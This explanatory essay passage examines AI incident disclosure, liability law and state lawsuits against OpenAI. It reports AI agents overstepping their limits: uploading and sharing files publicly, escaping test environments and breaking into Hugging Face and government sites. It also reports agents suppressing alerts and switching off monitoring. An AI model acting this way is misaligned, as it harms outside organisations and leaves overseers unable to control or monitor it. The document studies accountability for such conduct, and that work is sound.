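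The figure also doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. METR mentions that one set of experiments in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If only a few of the 80 incidents did damage and OpenAI ran millions of tests in the same period, the rate of damaging incidents would be very low, though still too high if one of them involved a hospital. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the date of each incident, a one-line description and the type of organisation affected, which wouldn't help anyone repeat the attacks.

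California's claim about what OpenAI said in private is so far only an allegation. If accurate, it is a good example of what Bovens means by a forum, because the attorney general could ask OpenAI a direct question and expect an answer, which the public couldn't do.

### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

On 16 September OpenAI published the six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of rules for deciding which incidents to disclose. The rules cover cases in which a model behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI conceding that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". The company had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, or had added them to a new model's system card.

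The public sometimes learned of incidents only months later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test of how well a model cited public information. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. OpenAI disclosed this about 11 months later. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared some through a public website, and the public heard about it five months later.

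Under the new rules, any employee can report a possible case. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether it needs further investigation. Investigators then look at what happened, what is still unclear, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether OpenAI should publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
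- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It sets no timetable for complex cases, such as those that require it to notify other organisations.

These rules are an improvement because they cover behaviour that falls short of a security breach, so OpenAI could no longer leave out a case like the German wiki simply because it wasn't a breach. OpenAI says it will publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards* adds that the company will favour transparency when it isn't sure how significant a case is.

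But the most serious cases have no deadline. OpenAI told Reuters that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone onto the slow track, according to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. A company can have good reasons to take its time, since it shouldn't describe a weakness in someone else's software before they have fixed it, and the police may ask for silence. It can still give a short notice at once and a full report later, as OpenAI did in July. The rules would be stronger if they required both.

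The rules also leave every important decision to OpenAI's staff: whether an employee's report deserves investigation, which track the case belongs on, whether outsiders were affected and whether to publish. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until then, nobody outside the company can tell whether an unpublished case was trivial or embarrassing. OpenAI says the six reports aren't a complete account of the cases it knows about and don't show their full range or severity.

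A company could make this easier to check without publishing every case. Each quarter it could say how many reports its employees made, how many it investigated, how many it published and how many were still on the slow track. It could also let an outside assessor read a random sample of the cases it kept private. If the assessor thought several should have been public, readers would know how much to trust the company's judgement about the rest.

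### Who else can break the news?

In August, Freedman and Hadfield argued that the public knew about these failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. They were right about Anthropic's breaches, but less accurate about the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had announced five days before OpenAI did. A month after they wrote, outsiders exposed the German wiki. The public can therefore learn of failures from sources other than developers, but each of those sources sees only part of what happens.

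Victims have the strongest reason to speak, since their customers may be in danger. They can describe what happened on their own computers, but usually not who did it or why. Hugging Face also had its own security staff and the confidence to publish what they found. Anthropic's three victims didn't detect anything, and nobody watches a disused wiki. A small business might also never notice a break-in, or might keep quiet about one for fear of losing customers.

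Outside researchers are good at finding what agents leave behind in public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* names four people who found the wiki, including Sydney Von Arx, who later criticised the terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments. Such researchers can look at a public website without a developer's permission, but they can't see inside a private network, so they are likely to miss an agent that stole something and left no trace.

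Journalists can connect the two kinds of evidence. In the wiki case, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the posts, which researchers couldn't have learned from the posts themselves. But journalists also make mistakes and tend to prefer dramatic stories. A reader who counted headlines might conclude that OpenAI's agents are much worse than everyone else's, when the only difference may be that more reporters are looking at OpenAI.

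Employees know things that victims and researchers can't find out, including what a company's leaders were told. Whistleblowers claimed that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer, and also provided the figures on how little computing power the company gave its Superalignment team. OpenAI chose to leave its response out of METR's investigation, so an employee may be the only person who could tell the public whether the company's account of June and July is complete.

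A whistleblower's claim still needs checking. An employee may have seen only part of a decision, or may have a grudge against the manager who made it. Her account is stronger if she was present for the decision, has documents, or agrees with colleagues who spoke separately. The six people who talked about Superalignment's computing power gave similar accounts, which is better evidence than one anonymous source, though readers couldn't tell whether the six had discussed their accounts with each other first. A specific denial from the company is also stronger evidence than a refusal to comment.

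Employees risk a lot by speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested equity of people who left and then criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and the company dropped them. California now accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. The dismissals of October 2026, whatever the reason for them, may also discourage staff from speaking up. OpenAI's new rules let employees report an incident inside the company, but if the company doesn't act on the report, the employee still has to decide whether to take it outside.

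Incident databases collect what all these people find. The AI Incident Database began in 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development launched a similar monitor in 2023. They help researchers see whether the same kind of failure keeps happening at different companies. Both depend heavily on news reports, so they can't include a breach that nobody has made public, and a rise in entries may only reflect more press interest.

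### Do companies suffer for being candid?

When a company admits to an incident, its critics can use the admission against it. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's disclosures. The campaign groups' complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement that the insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. When OpenAI published its new rules, it wrote that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A plaintiff will very likely quote that statement at some point.

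METR says in a footnote that it was aware its report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. METR was right to admit this influence, but it means readers of an independent report have to allow for some tact towards the company that let the investigators in.

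A company might keep quiet about an incident to save money. Suppose that announcing it would cost $30 million in legal fees and lost business, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of outsiders finding out anyway. If the company cares only about money, it will stay silent unless being caught would cost more than $150 million, since a fifth of $150 million is $30 million. If researchers and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 60 per cent, that threshold would fall to $50 million. Governments can also encourage disclosure by reducing its cost or making concealment more expensive.

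The evidence that AI companies are being punished for candour is mixed. OpenAI says California has singled it out, and the state does have more to quote because OpenAI published a long report. But the state is also suing over the attack itself, which Hugging Face would have disclosed anyway, and over what it says OpenAI kept from the public. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic volunteered three breaches that nobody else had noticed, and no state had sued over such attacks before California sued OpenAI. The campaign groups did sue Anthropic, but the same complaint also named Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI. Anthropic's warning about insurance comes from the papers it filed to sell shares, where the law requires companies to describe their risks, so quoting it hardly punishes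 voluntary disclosure.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI developers could protect a company that promptly reported an agent uploading a file it shouldn't have, as OpenAI's did in October 2025. It wouldn't protect OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into, or protect a developer that waited 11 months to report an incident.

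## What do the courts and the law require of AI companies?

The law sometimes lets people off on purpose, as with pilots who report their own mistakes, and sometimes because it has no rule against what they did. A man who has a lifebelt at his feet and watches a stranger drown deserves blame, but in most American states he has broken no law, because nobody has a general duty to rescue strangers. OpenAI starts from the same principle when it claims that it had no legal duty to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

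The law can also make people pay when they have done nothing wrong, as when a careful employer is liable for an employee's mistake. A court ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a developer deserves blame.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested testing this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

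Suppose a developer could properly isolate its test environment for $2 million. Without that precaution, its agents have a 1 per cent chance of escaping and doing $500 million of damage to other people, an expected loss of $5 million. The precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to $1 million. It would prevent $4 million of expected harm for $2 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

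Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and a version of it to defective products. The table shows what the developer would pay on average, including the cost of the precaution.

| Rule | Skips the precaution | Takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can always prove what the developer did | $5 million | $2 million |
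| Negligence, if victims can prove it one time in four | $1.25 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $3 million |

Both rules would give the developer a reason to take the precaution if courts could always see the evidence, but the evidence is usually on the developer's own computers. If victims can prove carelessness only 25 per cent of the time, skipping the precaution is cheaper for the developer, and it stays cheaper until victims can prove carelessness 40 per cent of the time. Strict liability avoids this problem because victims don't have to prove carelessness.

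The rules also differ in who bears the harm that remains when a developer is careful. Unless the developer is strictly liable, its neighbours bear $1 million of expected losses from each round of tests, and $10 million from ten rounds. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under negligence, a careful company therefore has little reason to limit how often it does something dangerous.

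The most obvious objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for harm even if it did everything anyone could ask to prevent it. That would be unfair as a punishment, but it is easier to defend as a way of deciding whether the developer or a stranger bears the cost of the developer's business. A more serious objection is that strict liability may keep useful models off the market. A medical model might save many lives while earning its maker far less than those lives are worth, so a maker that has to pay for every injury may decide not to release it.

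Strict liability also works badly when a company can't pay. A developer with only $100 million could lose no more than that in an accident, so skipping the precaution would cost it $1 million on average and taking it would cost $2.2 million. Compulsory insurance might help, but Anthropic has warned that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

Under strict liability, victims still have to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agent had attacked it, and strict liability would not have helped it find out. A company that must pay for all harm traced to it may even have more reason to hide the evidence. Courts also don't need to ask whether the company was careful, so the public may never find out. A negligence trial is slower and harder for victims to win, but it examines the company's conduct.

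Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, under either rule, that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law contradicts Matthias's conclusion that no one can be liable for what a learning machine does, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame.

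### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 parties not yet identified. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them.

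The first of California's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents access other people's systems without permission. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, the agents took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

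Much of this claim concerns a gap between what OpenAI said and did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to stop them doing damage outside. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact removed safeguards from its experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. TheWrap reports a further allegation that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them.

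Removing the safeguards is the least damaging of these allegations. A developer has to test a model without them to learn how dangerous it is, though this makes isolating the test more important. The missed signs are more damaging, because OpenAI's own report describes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. But the state also has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people, which will depend on their exact wording and dates. A company with poor monitoring could still truthfully say "We monitor our models", while a promise of constant oversight would be much easier to disprove.

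The state also relies on what OpenAI disclosed after the attack. In one such disclosure, in early October, OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other developers may have the same weakness. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

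The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that hacking tests are valuable because they show what a model can do before release, but that would justify only running the tests, not isolating them poorly.

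States have had mixed results with nuisance claims against companies. A California appeals court held paint makers liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that nuisance law didn't cover how a company makes and sells a lawful product. In California's case against OpenAI, the agents were still being tested and attacked outsiders directly, so the claim doesn't depend on customers misusing a product. It therefore looks more like a traditional nuisance claim, such as one against a factory whose fumes drift over a town.

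California Attorney General Rob Bonta has said that nobody should build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, and that "whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). But cars and toys have detailed federal safety standards. There is no such standard for isolating an AI agent, so a judge would have to decide how much isolation was enough.

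California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 incidents that the state says OpenAI admitted, each defendant would pay at most $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, counting individual communications such as brochures as violations.

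An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than a fine. A judge could require particular kinds of isolation and monitoring, have the company report to the court on its testing, and punish it if it didn't comply. None of OpenAI's voluntary promises requires it to account for its testing to a body that can penalize it.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out. It also told the Associated Press that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up rules for identifying misaligned behaviour. These steps are relevant to whether the court needs to order further changes, but they came after the attack, so they can't show that OpenAI was careful before it.

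A company also cannot fully defend itself by showing that other companies have the same problem. In 1932 Learned Hand's court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings, and few tugs carried one. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. OpenAI's point is stronger as a complaint about fairness. If other developers tested their agents just as carelessly, California should investigate them too. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

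The state may find it easier to show that the harm was foreseeable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's argument that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that has publicly described a kind of harm can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI told investigators. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can settle this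 by reviewing what OpenAI handed over, but the public can't see that material.

The state sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, and the lawsuit gives it stronger powers to demand documents and question witnesses. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, but the newsletter added nothing to the case. No court has ruled on either claim.

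### The lawsuits from Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI over its public chatbot, ChatGPT, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit names five OpenAI companies as well as Altman and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company suppressed warnings from its own staff, hid serious risks, and marketed ChatGPT to children as safe. The state also alleges that ChatGPT is addictive and collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight.

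Florida's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Because the state pleaded strict liability as well as negligence, it can still win if it fails to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Florida Attorney General's Office says the complaint accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". His position as chief executive isn't enough to prove that, so the state will have to tie him to particular decisions to make him pay personally. Florida prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of the Florida State University shooting.

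Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't one. Infobae reports that in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the company called ChatGPT a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida took a different view of Character.AI's app, allowing product claims about defects in its design, which she distinguished from complaints about the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company settled before her reasoning could be tested at trial or on appeal.

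In September, Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. Florida could answer that the pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end it at any time.

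Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations. The rulings could still differ, because each state filed in its own courts under its own laws.

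The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include the products encouraging suicide, feeding paranoia and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also say OpenAI gathered children's data without proper consent and built ChatGPT to flatter users so that they would depend on it. They cite the company's pledge of computing power for safety research and the age ratings it claimed for its app, 12 and over or 13 and over, as evidence that it only appeared to take safety seriously. Iowa has added a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

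According to the Associated Press, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Both sides could be partly right, since a product can have real protections that are much weaker than advertised.

The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. A judge would find that order very hard to enforce, because researchers don't agree on how to measure alignment. An order to isolate tests from the internet, or to let an independent expert inspect them, would be narrower but easier to check.

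### A lawsuit to stop five developers

Four campaign groups went much further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They want a court to forbid the five from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times. Like California, the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law and say the companies are creating a public nuisance.

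The groups first have to show that they may sue. California voters decided in 2004 that private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, but money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

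The complaint relies on both past incidents and possible future catastrophes. Platkin LLP, the law firm that filed it, cites reports that Anthropic's models gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and got behind a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts. The firm also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". The incidents might justify an order to keep agents out of other people's systems. To justify a freeze, the groups need to prove that models that don't exist yet are dangerous. An executive's guess doesn't prove that, though it makes the company look reckless for continuing.

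A freeze would also affect many people who aren't in court, including patients waiting for treatments that better models might help find. It wouldn't bind developers in China. Judges often leave decisions with such broad effects to legislatures, so the groups are more likely to get a limited order than the one they asked for. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond.

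### What can a trial reveal?

Lawsuits can produce evidence that no system card contains. During discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. OpenAI's outside assessors can't read its internal Slack messages, but a court can order the company to hand over any that are relevant to the case. Lying under oath is a crime, so witnesses have a stronger reason to tell the truth than people answering a journalist do.

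The public usually can't see documents exchanged in discovery unless someone files them with the court or uses them at trial, and even then a judge can seal sensitive ones. Outsiders can challenge this secrecy. Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, asked the judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation to open the records, and she later ordered the release of the chat logs, which run to more than 4,000 pages.

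A private settlement, like those in the Character.AI cases, can end this process before the evidence comes out, so the next family has to start again. But when Minnesota settled with the big tobacco companies in 1998, it required them to make millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers still use them. The states suing OpenAI could insist on similar disclosure, at least for records of incidents and safety decisions.

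### What must developers tell the state?

Lawsuits usually start after someone has been hurt, while disclosure laws require companies to report risks earlier. In the United States, the states have written most of the disclosure laws for frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois legislators have written SB 315. The table compares the California and New York laws with the European Union's AI Act.

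| Law | What the largest developers must report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | New York State | Information about the company's safety framework, and yearly reports from a new state office |
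| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request; serious incidents without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary of the material used to train the model |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must follow the safety frameworks they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can sue. The law makes some of the promises from Seoul enforceable, though each company still writes its own framework and can make it thin, as Gallagher says Anthropic did.

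The company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that information is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company was honest about its reasons.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about whether OpenAI's agents met those conditions. That may be one reason California brought its two claims under much older laws.

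If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office can act on them, but residents will see only the yearly summary, which must not identify the companies. Residents could learn that six incidents occurred without learning whether all six happened at one developer.

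New York's deadline of 72 hours is shorter, but it runs only from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation would postpone it. OpenAI, for instance, took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law.

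Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, dealt with the auditors. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. In its original form, the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries those models caused. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, like the bond issuers who chose their own rating agencies. A patient injured by a certified model could have lost her claim because of an inspection she knew nothing about. It would be safer to let courts treat the certificate as evidence of care, which her lawyers could challenge.

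AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency. The agency would have published information about them and taken complaints of misconduct from the public. But the bill didn't by itself require any developer to have an audit.

SB 53 also gives whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must give them monthly updates on their reports.

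The protection doesn't cover contractors, or engineers who see something alarming but whose jobs have nothing to do with safety. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. So even if the researchers OpenAI fired in October are right about why they were fired, this part of SB 53 might not protect them, though other employment laws could. An employee who wants its protection would do better to take her concerns to Bonta's office, which has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

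### What has the federal government done?

Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on AI safety. Barmann noted in November that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a broad bill then before Congress. The Democrats had just won back Congress in the midterm elections and were calling for regulation. President Trump has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, as in the White House accord, although he has said he is open to more guardrails.

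In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a judge strikes it down or Congress overrides it. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, and a strong one would also protect people in states without such laws. But overriding the state laws before passing a federal one would leave nobody with the power to demand these reports.

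Federal law already requires some AI developers to disclose their business risks, and this requirement led to Anthropic's warning about insurance. Investors can sue if the disclosure is materially misleading. Because the requirement exists to protect investors, a company has to disclose a danger to other people only if it could also cost shareholders money.

### Inspection and compensation in Europe

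The EU's AI Act gives its regulator, the AI Office, more power to check on companies than either state law does. Developers of the most capable general models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

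A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. They also agree to report a death linked to a model within 10 days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Most of this stays confidential. Companies need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where that is necessary to deal with the risks, so Europeans have to trust their regulator to read the full versions.

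The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives an injured person a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. Someone hurt by a chatbot could sue the company that made it and, if the model inside was defective, the model's developer.

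The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant records, such as those from testing, once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible. Trade secrets are protected. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

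In most countries, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a situation similar to Matthias's case of the unpredictable machine. The directive also compensates only individuals and doesn't cover property used solely for business, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to claim compensation from OpenAI.

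If the patient on warfarin lived in Europe, she might face another obstacle. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that inaccurate advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information likewise isn't a product. A developer could argue that its chatbot's recommendation of ibuprofen was only information. The patient could answer that the chatbot, unlike a newspaper, tailored its advice to her, and that the defect is in the software that produced the answer.
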